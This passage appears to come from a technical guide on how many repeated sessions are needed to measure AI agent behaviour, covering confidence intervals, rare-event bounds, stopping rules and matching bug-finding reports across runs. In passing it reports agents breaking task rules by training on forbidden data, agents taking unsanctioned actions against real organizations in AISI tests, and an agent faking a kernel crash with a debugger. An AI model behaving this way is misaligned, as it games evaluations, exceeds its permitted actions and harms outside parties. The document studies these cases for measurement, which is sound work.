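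Joshi and colleagues, by contrast, argue for distributional reproducibility and semantic stability over bitwise determinism as the default aim. Distributional reproducibility means that the frequencies of different results stay stable, and semantic stability means that the meaning stays the same even if the words change. In their experiments, models that looked perfectly reliable on a standard prompt failed substantially more often when the researchers paraphrased or reordered it. Testing only the standard prompt, once and without sampling, would have missed those failures.

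This is a good argument against relying on one deterministic output, but not against deterministic servers, which can also sample at temperatures above zero. Xin and colleagues reproduced sampled outputs bit for bit by fixing the seed, even when the other requests in the batch changed. With a server like this and a frozen environment, an engineer could run the code review with twenty different seeds to estimate how often the agent reports the missing permission check, and could reproduce any of those sessions later.

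Twenty sessions with the same seed would amount to one sample, as would twenty replays of a log. The agent could take a different path if the engineer wrote "check this repository for bugs" instead of "review this repository for bugs", or if a test took 0.02 seconds longer. Comparisons have the same problem. If the engineer edits the harness's instructions and the agent then misses the bug, exact repetition would show that the edit changed the result of that session, but not that the new instructions are worse. A harmless rewording might also have sent the agent down a different path.

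## How many sessions it takes to estimate how often a behaviour occurs

Suppose the engineer runs the code review ten times under one configuration, and the agent reports the missing permission check in three sessions. The observed frequency is 30%, but the long-run probability p could easily be 15% or 50%. A short calculation shows which values of p are consistent with this result.

### From a count to an interval

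The calculation treats each session as a yes or no for one behaviour, such as reporting this bug or deleting a test. If every session has the same probability p of a yes, and no session affects another, the number of yeses k in n sessions follows a binomial distribution:

P(k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n sessions are the yeses. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) uses this model for repeated attempts at a single task. In this model, the observed frequency p̂ = k/n has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 14 percentage points for ten sessions when p is 30%.

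The simplest 95% interval, called the Wald interval, is p̂ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated using p̂ in place of the unknown p. If the agent reports the bug in 3 of 10 sessions, the interval is 2% to 58%. If it reports the bug in 0 of 10, the interval is 0% to 0%, which wrongly implies that ten sessions are enough to prove the agent never reports the bug.

The Wilson interval avoids this by computing the standard error from each candidate value of p instead of from p̂. It keeps every p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the observed frequency. Solving for the two ends gives

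[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For a behaviour seen in 3 of 10 sessions, the 95% Wilson interval is (0.492 ± 0.343)/1.384, or about 11% to 60%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which reports success rates from ten trials per task, lists the interval for every possible count, including 0% to 28% for 0 of 10, 24% to 76% for 5 of 10 and 72% to 100% for 10 of 10. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses Wilson intervals because its samples were small and many of its rates were close to zero, conditions in which Wald intervals perform poorly.

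The exact interval, which gave 2.5% to 100% for one success in one session, is also called the Clopper–Pearson interval. For 3 successes in 10 sessions, it runs from 7% to 65%. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves that the one-sided version of this limit is wrong no more often than its stated error rate, for any number of sessions and any true frequency, as long as the sessions are independent and identically distributed. The exact interval is somewhat wider than necessary because a count can only change in whole steps. The 95% Wilson interval is approximate, and at some true frequencies it contains the true value slightly less than 95% of the time. It is a good default for describing how often a behaviour occurs, but the exact limit is better if someone will rely on it as a guarantee.

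### Sessions for a chosen margin

To plan an experiment, the engineer can turn the standard error around. For a margin of error m at 95% confidence, the number of sessions is roughly

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

| Margin | p near 50% | p near 30% | p near 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 96 | 81 | 35 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 323 | 139 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 2,017 | 865 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many sessions. The product p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, so an engineer who has no idea of the frequency can safely use the first column. The entry of 35 is rough because an interval around 10% is noticeably lopsided with so few sessions.

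Most published studies use far fewer sessions than this. If a behaviour appears in 6 of 20 sessions, the 95% Wilson interval for its frequency is 15% to 52%. Jarmak calls three repeats a workable minimum because they stop one freak result from deciding a comparison. But three repeats are close to useless for estimating frequency. Even if the behaviour appears in all three, the exact 95% interval is 29% to 100%. Jarmak's more helpful advice is to write down, before the first session, the smallest difference that would change the decision, and to calculate the number of sessions from that. For example, an engineer who only wants to know whether the agent finds the bug more than half the time doesn't need a margin of error of five percentage points.

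### Rare behaviour and zero sightings

A margin of ±5 points is no help with a behaviour that occurs in 1% of sessions. The more useful number is how many sessions it takes to see the behaviour at all. One session misses it with probability 1 − p, so n independent sessions all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives the number of sessions for a 95% chance of at least one sighting:

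n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| True frequency | Sessions for a 95% chance of at least one sighting |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of runs needed depends on how often the behaviour occurs, which the engineer rarely knows well. OpenAI's o3 found Heelan's known kernel vulnerability in 8 of 100 runs. At a rate of 8%, someone would need 36 runs for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. But the Wilson interval for that rate is 4% to 15%, and at the low end the number of runs needed doubles to about 72.

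The same equation works in reverse when nothing turns up. After n sessions without a sighting, the upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, this limit is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. When 0 of 30 sessions show the behaviour, the rule gives 10%, and the exact figure is 9.5%. Thirty sessions with no deletions are therefore compatible with an agent that deletes a test in nearly one session out of ten.

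This limit is one-sided, so all of the 5% error is on one side. The two-sided interval puts 2.5% on each side and has an upper limit of 11.6% for 0 of 30. A one-sided limit suits a claim that something is rare, because the claim is wrong only if the frequency is too high. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses a one-sided limit to plan an audit of false alarms and gets the same 2,995 clean trials for a limit below 0.1%.

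A plan that allows no violations can fail an agent that meets the target. Suppose a team wants to show that its agent breaks a rule in less than 1% of sessions, and schedules 299 sessions. If the true frequency is 0.5%, the chance of seeing no violations is only 22%. Even at 0.1%, the team would see at least one violation about a quarter of the time. The plan can allow for one violation, but the team then needs 473 sessions to show the same 1% limit, or 628 to allow for two. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) tabulates such limits at 90% confidence. With 100 trials, its upper limit is 2.3% after no unsafe events, 3.8% after one and 9.1% after five.

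If no session shows the behaviour, the lower limit on its estimated rate also stays at zero, however many sessions are run. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) lists this as one of the main weaknesses of the exact confidence interval for harmful output, because getting a lower limit above zero requires an extremely large sample when the behaviour is rare.

With enough sessions, sampling error stops being the main problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If a behaviour occurred in 1% of 54,000 independent sessions, the margin of error would be under 0.1 percentage points. OpenAI warns that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. The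 margin of error applies only to sessions like those in the sample, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test or is given a different kind of task.

### Rule-breaking in 312 sessions

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka published one of the few counts of a rare behaviour with many sessions per configuration. In the largest part of their experiment, they paired each of three harnesses (pi, OpenCode and Hermes) with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. The agent's task was to improve a program that predicts late flights. The rules let it train on one file of flights and check its progress on a second. In five of the 312 sessions, the delivered program also trained on the second file. In another five, it computed features from the batch of flights it was supposed to score, which the rules also forbid.

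Ten of 312 is 3.2%, with a Wilson interval of 1.8% to 5.8%. This is an average over six configurations. The counts for each pairing are too small to say much:

| Harness and model | Rule-breaking sessions | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| pi, GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 of 52 | 0% to 7% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.3 Flash | 1 of 52 | 0.3% to 10% |
| Hermes, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 of 52 | 4% to 21% |
| pi, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 1 of 52 | 0.3% to 10% |
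| OpenCode, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 0 of 52 | 0% to 7% |
| Hermes, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 3 of 52 | 2% to 16% |

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to compare two small counts. For the most extreme pair, 0 of 52 and 5 of 52, it computes how often a random split of the 104 sessions into two halves would put all five rule-breaking sessions in the same half. The probability is 5.7%, slightly above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The evidence for a real difference is weaker still because this pair was picked after seeing the counts, as the widest of fifteen possible comparisons.

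Grouping the sessions by harness makes the pattern look stronger. Hermes ran a third of the sessions but accounts for 8 of the 10 violations, and Fisher's test against the other two harnesses combined gives p = 0.003. But this grouping was chosen after seeing the counts, so the result is a reason to run new sessions and does not establish a difference between harnesses. In a later set of 156 sessions on a larger model, GLM-5.3, pi and Hermes each delivered a usable program that followed the rules in 47 of its 52 sessions, which offers little support for the pattern.

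The number of sessions needed to separate two frequencies is much larger than most people would guess. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% level, each side needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For rates of 10% and 20%, this is 7.84 × 0.25/0.01, or about 200 sessions per side. Fisher's test is somewhat conservative, so it requires closer to 220. Distinguishing 10% from 50% takes only about 20 sessions per side, while distinguishing 1% from 2% takes more than 2,300. With 52 sessions per pairing, only a very large difference in rule-breaking was likely to be detected.

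These figures also depend on how reliably someone can tell whether the behaviour occurred. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka ran two automatic traces over every delivered program, one for each kind of violation. They read every hit and judged that seven were not violations. They point out that any kind of violation that neither trace looks for would have gone undetected. The interval accounts only for sampling variation, not for missed violations.

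### An evaluator's count

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on cyber-attack challenges with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. Some of the agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs across seven models and found 19 such actions in 10 of the runs.

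The numerator should be the 10 sessions with an unsanctioned action, not the 19 actions. An agent that has taken one such action may be much more likely to take another in the same session, so the actions are not independent, while separate sessions can be. Ten of 122 sessions is 8.2%, with a Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%.

That figure does not describe any one of the seven models. Lagonsin reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Those two actions must have come from one or two runs, which leaves eight or nine for Mythos 5. AlgeriaTech, a news site, puts the number of Mythos 5 runs at 43. If that is right, the frequency for Mythos 5 was 19% or 21%, with an interval somewhere between 10% and 35%, and the frequency for the other six models together was one or two in 79. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper as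 saying that the runs were split over two challenges, so even the count for Mythos 5 may mix two different frequencies. The conditions were also deliberately permissive, so the figure does not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use.

### Tasks pooled as if they were one

Pooling several tasks causes a similar problem. Milletarì and Kundu simulated twenty sessions on each of twenty tasks, with success probabilities that differed from task to task. The overall average was 48%. Treating all 400 results as independent, as a single binomial interval does, gave a standard error of 2.5 points. Treating the tasks as a sample of twenty gave 7.3 points, 2.9 times as much.

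Their formula shows where the difference comes from. With M tasks and N sessions per task, the variance of the average is

τ²/M + q/(NM)

where τ² is the variance of the true success probabilities across tasks, and q is the average of p(1 − p). More sessions per task shrink only the second term. After a thousand sessions on each task, the engineer would know the agent's frequencies on these twenty tasks very well and still have seen only twenty tasks.

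The appropriate error therefore depends on the claim. It is 7.3 points for a claim about tasks in general and 2.0 points for a claim about these twenty tasks, where only the second term counts. The pooled figure of 2.5 points is not the right error for either claim.

*Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) pools 50 tasks with five runs each into one Wilson interval with n = 250, although it also reports an interval based on the five run averages. *SpatialBench* (2025) averages the three runs of each of its 146 tasks and treats the 146 averages as the sample, which is better for a claim about tasks in general. *Notes2Skills* (2026) does much the same with laboratory files. Its method called the model five times per file and made the right decision on all 22 files in one set, and the reported interval is 85% to 100%. Counting the 110 calls instead would have raised the lower end to 97%, even though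 they cover the same 22 files.

### Sessions that share memory

Sessions are also not independent if one leaves behind something the next can use. Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on factory scheduling problems in *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, and gave one session the code from an earlier session and the best result known so far. They disclose this, so readers can treat that session separately, but notes left in a working folder by accident are harder to spot.

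If sessions come in groups of m that share something, and r is the correlation between results within a group, n sessions carry about as much information as

n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

independent ones. Twenty sessions in four groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5, are worth about seven. The cure is a fresh container for every session. If sharing is part of how the team uses the agent, the whole chain of sessions becomes the unit to repeat and count.

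### When to stop

An engineer who watches the results come in will be tempted to stop when they look satisfying, which can bias the estimate. Suppose the agent reports the bug in 10% of sessions, and the engineer runs sessions until the first report, then divides one by the number of sessions. That estimate averages 26%, because a report in the first session gives 100%, while no estimate can be more than 10 percentage points too low.

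Significance tests have the same problem. If the engineer compares two identical agents after each of five equal batches and stops at the first result below the 5% threshold, the chance of a false alarm is about 14%. Choosing among finished sessions is a similar mistake. The seven highest-scoring programs from the 312 flight-delay sessions all broke a rule, so anyone who looked only at the best results would have found a rate of rule-breaking far above 3%.

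The easiest remedy is to fix the number of sessions in advance and run them all. If that is too expensive, several stopping rules remain valid as long as the engineer writes them down first:

- Stop at the k-th sighting, with k at least 2, and estimate the frequency as (k − 1)/(n − 1). If the fifth sighting comes in session 41, the estimate is 4/40, or 10%.
- Plan a small number of looks and use a stricter interval at each. With five looks, a 99% interval each time keeps the overall error at or below 5%.
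- Use a confidence sequence, a kind of interval that stays valid at every sample size at once. It is wider than an ordinary interval with the same number of sessions.

A test that requires 299 clean sessions can stop at the first violation, because the agent has already failed. The team must not then repeat the test and ignore the failed attempt. An agent whose true violation rate is 1% passes such a test 5% of the time, but a team that tries up to ten times has a 40% chance of getting a pass.

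### Sessions that crash

Some sessions end without a result because the container runs out of memory or the provider stops responding. Leaving them out can bias the estimate if crashing is related to the behaviour, and it often is. Suppose the engineer starts 40 code reviews, ten exceed the memory limit, and the agent reports the missing check in 9 of the 30 that finish, or 30%. An agent that opens many files is more likely both to run out of memory and to find the missing check. Depending on what the ten crashed sessions would have shown, the frequency without crashes could be from 22.5% (9 of 40) to 47.5% (19 of 40), before allowing for sampling error. Running more sessions would not narrow that range if a quarter of them kept crashing.

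If the behaviour is reporting a finding, the engineer can count a crashed session as a no, because the agent reported nothing, and state the frequency as 9 of 40 sessions started. This is also how often someone who uses the agent under this memory limit will get the finding. If the behaviour is something the agent does along the way, such as deleting a test, a person should read the transcript up to the crash, because the agent may already have done it.

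In a preliminary study by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, three sessions with the Codex harness never started because a gateway rejected the format of its requests. They left these sessions out of the average scores but kept them in the published tally as a property of that pairing. On GLM-5.3, four delivered programs failed when the researchers tried to score them. They counted these as failed attempts, along with eight sessions in which the agent broke a rule, which gives a yield of 144 out of 156. The smaller model had half as many failures, six out of 156, but the difference is not statistically significant (Fisher's test, p = 0.22).

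A team can reasonably exclude sessions that stopped for a reason the agent could not have influenced, such as a power cut, if it decides which reasons qualify before seeing results. It should still publish how many sessions it started, how many finished, and why it excluded any.

### Adding a prior when sessions are few

None of these intervals gives the probability that p lies below some value. *Two Conformal Constructions* states that the 95% attached to its own limit is how often the procedure is right over many repeated audits. Concluding that "there is an 80% chance that the frequency is under 5%" requires a Bayesian estimate, which starts from a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value of p seemed before the sessions.

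The usual prior is a beta distribution with two parameters, a and b, which act like counts of yeses and noes from earlier sessions. After k yeses in n sessions, the parameters become a + k and b + n − k, and the estimated frequency is (a + k)/(a + b + n). Setting a = b = 1 treats every frequency as equally likely before the first session. With 3 yeses in 10 sessions, this flat prior gives an estimate of 33% and a 95% range of 11% to 61%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

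A prior is most useful if the engineer has relevant evidence from elsewhere. Suppose the agent reported the missing check in 6 of 20 sessions before a minor update to the harness, and in none of 5 sessions after it. The flat prior gives an estimate of 14%. If the engineer thinks the old sessions are still informative but deserve only half weight, they add 3 yeses and 7 noes to the flat prior, and the estimate becomes 24%. Both estimates are more sensible than 0%. The half weight is a judgement, and a reader who believes that the update changed everything should ignore the 24%. After 100 new sessions without a report, the two estimates would be 1.0% and 3.6%, so the choice of prior would matter much less.

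The prior has the most influence when the behaviour is rare and there are few sessions, which is also when people most want its help. If the behaviour appears in 0 of 30 sessions, the flat prior gives a 27% chance that the true frequency is below 1%. The Jeffreys prior (a = b = 0.5), another standard choice, puts more weight near zero and gives 56%. Both priors are meant to be neutral, and 30 sessions are too few to settle which figure is closer to the truth. After 299 sessions without the behaviour, the flat prior gives 95% and the Jeffreys prior 99%. A team that reports a Bayesian figure for a rare behaviour should therefore show it under at least two priors, next to the raw count.

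### Sessions required for common claims

The numbers below apply when the sessions are independent, all run under one configuration, and the sample size is chosen in advance. Claims that a frequency is above or below some value are based on a one-sided exact 95% confidence limit.

| Claim | Sessions required |
|---|---|
| "It can happen" | 1 confirmed sighting. For a 95% chance of getting one: 29 sessions if the true frequency is 10%, 299 if it is 1% |
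| "It usually happens" (more than half the time) | 5 of 5, or at least 15 of 20. With 20 sessions, an agent that does it 80% of the time has an 80% chance of meeting this standard; one that does it 70% of the time needs about 40 sessions for the same chance |
| "It happens about half the time" | 96 for ±10 points, 385 for ±5 points |
| "It happens less than 10% of the time" | 29 with no sightings, or 46 with one |
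| "It happens less than 1% of the time" | 299 with no sightings, or 473 with one |
| "It happens less than 0.1% of the time" | 2,995 with no sightings |
| "This agent does it 10% of the time and that one 20%" | About 200 for each agent |
| "It never happens" | No number is enough |

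## Which findings recur from session to session

If an engineer is checking for one known bug, each session either reports it or doesn't. But a code review usually starts without a known bug, and each session returns a list of findings. To see which findings recur, the engineer has to match reports across sessions, make a table with a row for each finding and a column for each session, and count the sessions that reported each finding. The counts depend on the rule for deciding whether two reports describe the same finding.

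### Deciding when two reports match

*Mjolnir* (2026), which describes a bug-finding agent for the firmware of security chips, counts two reports as the same bug if they name the same file and their line ranges are within 10 lines of each other. This rule is easy to apply, but it can merge two bugs in one function or split one bug that sessions locate in different places. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) compared agents' reports with published vulnerabilities and required the same file and enclosing function for a match. Their rule agreed with 59 of the 63 such decisions they had already made by hand.

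*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) matches reports by root cause. A language model reads two reports and decides whether fixing either bug would also fix the other. In a test against matches that experts had confirmed, 98.8% of the model's matches were correct and it found 97.6% of the true ones. This rule can recognize one bug described at two places in the code, but it is expensive. To merge the results of ten runs over 20 repositories, the model judged 180,287 pairs and reduced 27,737 reports to 7,472 findings. The matching cost $1,007, while the runs cost about $15 each.

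Suppose the engineer reviews the document-sharing site in four sessions and matches the reports by root cause:

| Finding | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing permission check on deletion | Line 40 | Line 46 | Line 40 | Line 88 of another file | 4 of 4 |
| No limit on upload size | Yes | No | Yes | No | 2 of 4 |
| Password written to a log | No | Yes | No | No | 1 of 4 |

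The union, the set of all findings that appear at least once, has three members. A common measure of overlap between two sessions is the Jaccard index, the number of findings they share divided by the number of distinct findings in the two lists together. Sessions 1 and 2 share one finding out of three, so their index is 0.33. With stricter rules, the same four lists look much less repeatable:

| Matching rule | Findings in the union | Highest frequency of the permission bug | Average Jaccard index |
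|---|---|---|---|
| Same line | 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.17 |
| Same function | 4 | 3 of 4 | 0.28 |
| Same root cause | 3 | 4 of 4 | 0.53 |

A looser matching rule never enlarges the union, and a merged finding appears in at least as many sessions as each finding it combines. The Jaccard index usually rises, although it can fall if the rule merges two findings that both sessions reported. Matching on the type of bug alone would be too loose, because the engineer would then count a missing check in the deletion function and another in the renaming function as one finding, even though they need separate fixes.

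Snyk, a company that sells a security scanner, ran five configurations of Claude five times each on ten small JavaScript projects (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026, *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*). Of 158 findings that matched one from Snyk's scanner, 134 (85%) recurred in all five runs, compared with only 22 of 161 other findings (14%). Different matching rules may explain part of this gap. A report could match the scanner on vulnerability type alone, but reports that didn't match the scanner counted as the same finding only if they agreed on type, file and line. If an agent placed the same unmatched bug at line 12 in one run and line 14 in the next, it would add two apparently unstable findings.

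Overlap between runs can be measured in several ways. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) compares the confirmed vulnerabilities from two runs of each of several models. The Jaccard index ranges from 0.35 to 0.83, and an average run finds about 68% to 91% of the vulnerabilities found by either run. Both ranges describe the same data, because two lists of equal length with Jaccard index J each cover (1 + J)/2 of their union. Since only confirmed findings are counted, false reports can't account for the variation.

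### Ten scans of the Pillow library

Wu and colleagues at IBM Research scanned one fixed version of Pillow, a Python library for handling images, ten times. Their system uses rules they extracted from past vulnerabilities, such as one about outside data reaching a shell command. A conventional program searches the code for places where a rule might apply and discards the ones that are clearly harmless. Every scan left the same 8,115 candidates, in the same 1,345 batches. An agent running OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then judged whether each candidate was a bug. Since the candidates never changed, the variation between scans came from the agent's judgements.

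Wu and colleagues repeated whole scans, each consisting of many small agent tasks. A finding is a location in the code that the agent judged to be buggy.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Findings per scan | 125 to 147 (average 134) |
| Findings in the union of ten scans | 243 |
| Found in all ten scans | 56 |
| Found in two to nine scans | 132 |
| Found in only one scan | 55 |
| Share of the union in an average scan | 55.3% |
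| Share of the union in three scans | 75.8% |
| Share of the union in five scans | 85.7% |

Each scan returned nearly the same number of findings, but the findings differed. On average, a second scan added 32 new findings and a third added 18.

The 55.3% figure depends on the number of scans as well as on the agent. After two scans, the union would have had about 166 members, and an average scan would have covered 81% of it. An overlap figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of sessions. Agreement on individual candidates was higher, with 93.1% of the 8,115 receiving the same verdict in all ten scans, but most of those were places that the agent rejected every time.

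One could read the 55.3% as the chance that any given finding appears in a scan. If all 243 findings had that chance, the expected number in all ten scans would be

243 × 0.553¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The actual number was 56. The same assumption predicts that about one finding would appear in exactly one scan, but 55 did. The findings therefore differ greatly in frequency, which the average does not show. Some are almost certain to appear in the next scan, while others will probably never appear again.

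Ten scans give only a rough estimate of how often a scan will find a given location. The exact 95% interval for that frequency is 69% to 100% for a location found in all ten scans and 0.3% to 45% for a location found in one. A location with a true frequency of 80% has an 11% chance of appearing in all ten scans, so some of the 56 locations found in all ten would probably be missing from at least one scan if ten more were run.

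Wu and colleagues also looked at why findings disappeared. The 243 findings were absent from a scan 1,087 times, 1,061 times because the agent had judged the location harmless and 26 times because it had given no verdict. Candidates in the same batch tended to change verdict together. The 509 candidates that the agent called buggy in some scans and harmless in others came from only 153 batches, with a correlation of 0.71 within batches and almost none between them. The agent apparently judged a batch partly as a whole, so the 243 findings carry less information than 243 independent ones would.

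A finding was more likely to recur when the agent made several separate judgements within one scan that the same location was buggy. Of these findings, 73.0% appeared in all ten scans, compared with 15.8% of those supported by only one judgement.

### Estimating what no session has reported

With 55 locations found only once, an eleventh scan would probably add more. Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species live in an area from repeated surveys. Wu and colleagues borrowed one of their methods, the Chao2 estimator:

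Ŝ = S + [(m − 1)/m] · Q₁² / (2Q₂)

S is the size of the union, m is the number of sessions, Q₁ is the number of findings seen in exactly one session and Q₂ the number seen in exactly two. For Pillow, Wu and colleagues estimate about 302 reportable locations. With S = 243, m = 10 and Q₁ = 55, this implies a Q₂ of about 23:

243 + 0.9 × 55² / (2 × 23) ≈ 302

On this estimate, ten scans found about 80% of the locations that the system could report, and an average scan found 44%.

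The formula comes from the binomial model. A finding with frequency p stays unseen in m sessions with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, and the probabilities of seeing it exactly once or twice have similar expressions. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected number of unseen findings is at least [(m − 1)/m] · Q₁²/(2Q₂), with Q₁ and Q₂ replaced by their expected values. The two sides are equal only if every finding has the same frequency. Chao2 therefore estimates a lower bound. *STADS* (2018), which applies such estimators to software testing, adds that Chao2 is unbiased if findings seen once and findings never seen have about the same frequency.

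The estimate is sensitive to small counts. It would be 319 if 18 locations had appeared in exactly two scans instead of 23, and 292 if 28 had. The estimate is even rougher for the five runs of *Mjolnir* with one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which reported 25 distinct issues, with 16 in only one run, 5 in two and 3 in all five. Chao2 gives 25 + 0.8 × 16²/(2 × 5), or about 45, so the five runs may have missed nearly half of the issues this agent could report.

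The number of distinct findings may have no obvious limit when an agent can report anything in a repository. Paina and colleagues ran the model GPT-5.6 Luna ten times and counted how many findings appeared in exactly one run, exactly two, and so on up to ten. A statistical model in which all findings are equally likely fitted these counts very badly, as did one with a finite pool of findings whose frequencies vary. Of their three statistical models, only the one that assumes an endless supply of ever rarer findings fitted. The total number of distinct findings grew from 5,689 after five runs to 7,472 after ten.

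The supply of new findings showed no sign of running out, though ten runs can't prove it is endless. Paina and colleagues point out that a repository contains a finite number of bugs, so a combined list of findings that keeps growing must eventually consist mostly of false reports. On average, only 57% of one Luna run's findings appeared in another run, compared with about 76% for two Pillow scans. The difference may come from Pillow's fixed list of candidates, though the two experiments also used different models and matching rules.

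### Repeated attempts at known bugs

Matching findings from different sessions is easier when researchers choose the bugs in advance. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Patch-to-PoC*, gave an agent the patches for 100 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. For each one, the agent had to write a program that would crash the unpatched kernel. With GPT-5.1 Codex Max, it succeeded on 56 in the first run and 52 in the second.

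| | Succeeded in the second run | Failed in the second run |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded in the first run | 45 | 11 |
| Failed in the first run | 7 | 37 |

The agent reproduced 63 of the 100 bugs in at least one of two runs, which had success rates of 56% and 52%. If every bug had been equally hard, at those rates it would have reproduced about 29 bugs in both runs and 79 in at least one. The actual results were more consistent because the agent could reproduce some bugs nearly every time and others hardly ever.

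Pu and colleagues then reran only the bugs that had failed in both runs. A third attempt added one success, for a total of 64, and further attempts added none. They conclude that the set of successes converges quickly. This is reasonable for the bugs as a group, because if 36 bugs all fail in one more round, their average chance of success is probably below about 8%. But with a one-sided 95% limit, a single bug that has failed four times could still have a success rate as high as 53%.

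Even here, someone has to decide what counts as the same bug. The automatic check accepted any kernel crash, because tracing a crash to its root cause automatically is hard. Pu and colleagues therefore inspected successful cases by hand. They also found four cases in which the agent had faked a crash with a debugger, and counted them as failures.

A smaller test on known flaws in web plugins gave less stable results. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), no model produced consistent results over three repeats, although Gemini came close.

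### Frequent findings and true findings

An agent can make the same mistake every time. One of Snyk's test projects contains a function that looks like a database query but only prints its input and returns an empty list. All 25 Claude runs reported that an attacker could inject database commands through it, which is impossible because there is no database. In another project, all 25 runs reported a similar injection flaw that Snyk's scanner had missed and that Tal and colleagues consider likely to be real. Since both findings appeared in every run, distinguishing them required reading the code.

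A finding that appears in only one run can still be a real bug. Project maintainers reviewed the reports from the first three of the five runs in *Mjolnir*, and all 24 counted as real bugs after the researchers settled disagreements. Sixteen issues appeared in only one of the five runs. The last two runs added only nine new issues, so at least seven of those 16 came from the first three runs and were real. The labels are open to doubt, though, because maintainers agreed only 51% of the time on the 56 reports in the wider study that more than one of them labelled.

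In the test of o3 on the Linux file server ksmbd, keeping only the findings that most sessions reported would have discarded a real vulnerability, which Heelan had found by hand before running the model. Only 8 of the 100 runs found it. Heelan also counted 66 runs that reported no bug and 28 false reports. These counts add up to 102, so they may not be exact or the categories may overlap. A majority vote would also have rejected the new vulnerability that Heelan discovered in the runs with the longer input.

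Reports of the same bug can also differ in whether their proposed fix works. Heelan's own first fix for the known vulnerability cleared a pointer after the program had freed the memory it pointed to, but a second connection could still use the pointer between those two steps. o3 made the same mistake in some reports and recognized the problem in others. A root-cause rule would count all of these reports as one finding, which is right for estimating how often o3 detects the bug but not for deciding which report to follow.

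How often a finding recurs is still useful for deciding what to check first. Paina and colleagues compared the agents' findings with bugs that maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. In an average Luna run, 7.0% of findings matched one of these bugs, compared with 10.5% of the findings that appeared in all ten runs. Both figures understate how many findings were real, because maintainers had not fixed most of the valid bugs. A panel of language models checked samples of findings from nine models and confirmed 85% of those on which it reached a verdict.

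Agreement from another model is weaker confirmation than it seems, because different models tend to find the same things. Among bugs that maintainers later fixed, another model had a 5% chance of finding one that none of nine Luna runs had found, and an 87% chance of finding one that all nine had found.

The Pillow scans stopped before any test on running software, so the 243 locations are not confirmed vulnerabilities. The figure of 302 is an estimate of what this system could report, not of how many flaws Pillow has. Wu and colleagues could check for missed bugs because Pillow's developers had disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities after the scanned version. A typical scan reported one of them, and the ten scans together reported four.

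More scans could have found at most one more of the 21 flaws, because only five reached the agent as candidates. The conventional program never listed 14 of the other 16, in eight cases because the system had no rule for that type of flaw, and its filter discarded the remaining two.

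## How many sessions it takes to measure variation or compare two agents

Some agent tasks have a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a session reports a bug, but many end in a score, such as the speed of an optimized program or the accuracy of a forecast. The usual measure of variation in scores is the run-to-run standard deviation, and a handful of sessions gives a very poor estimate of it.

### How well a few sessions measure spread

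If scores follow a normal distribution and n sessions have a standard deviation of s, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from

s√[(n − 1)/χ²₀.₉₇₅] to s√[(n − 1)/χ²₀.₀₂₅]

The two χ² values are quantiles of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

| Sessions | Interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 times the observed one |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 times |
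| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 times |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 times |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.2 times |

Three sessions with a standard deviation of 2 points are therefore compatible with a true value of 1 point or of 12.

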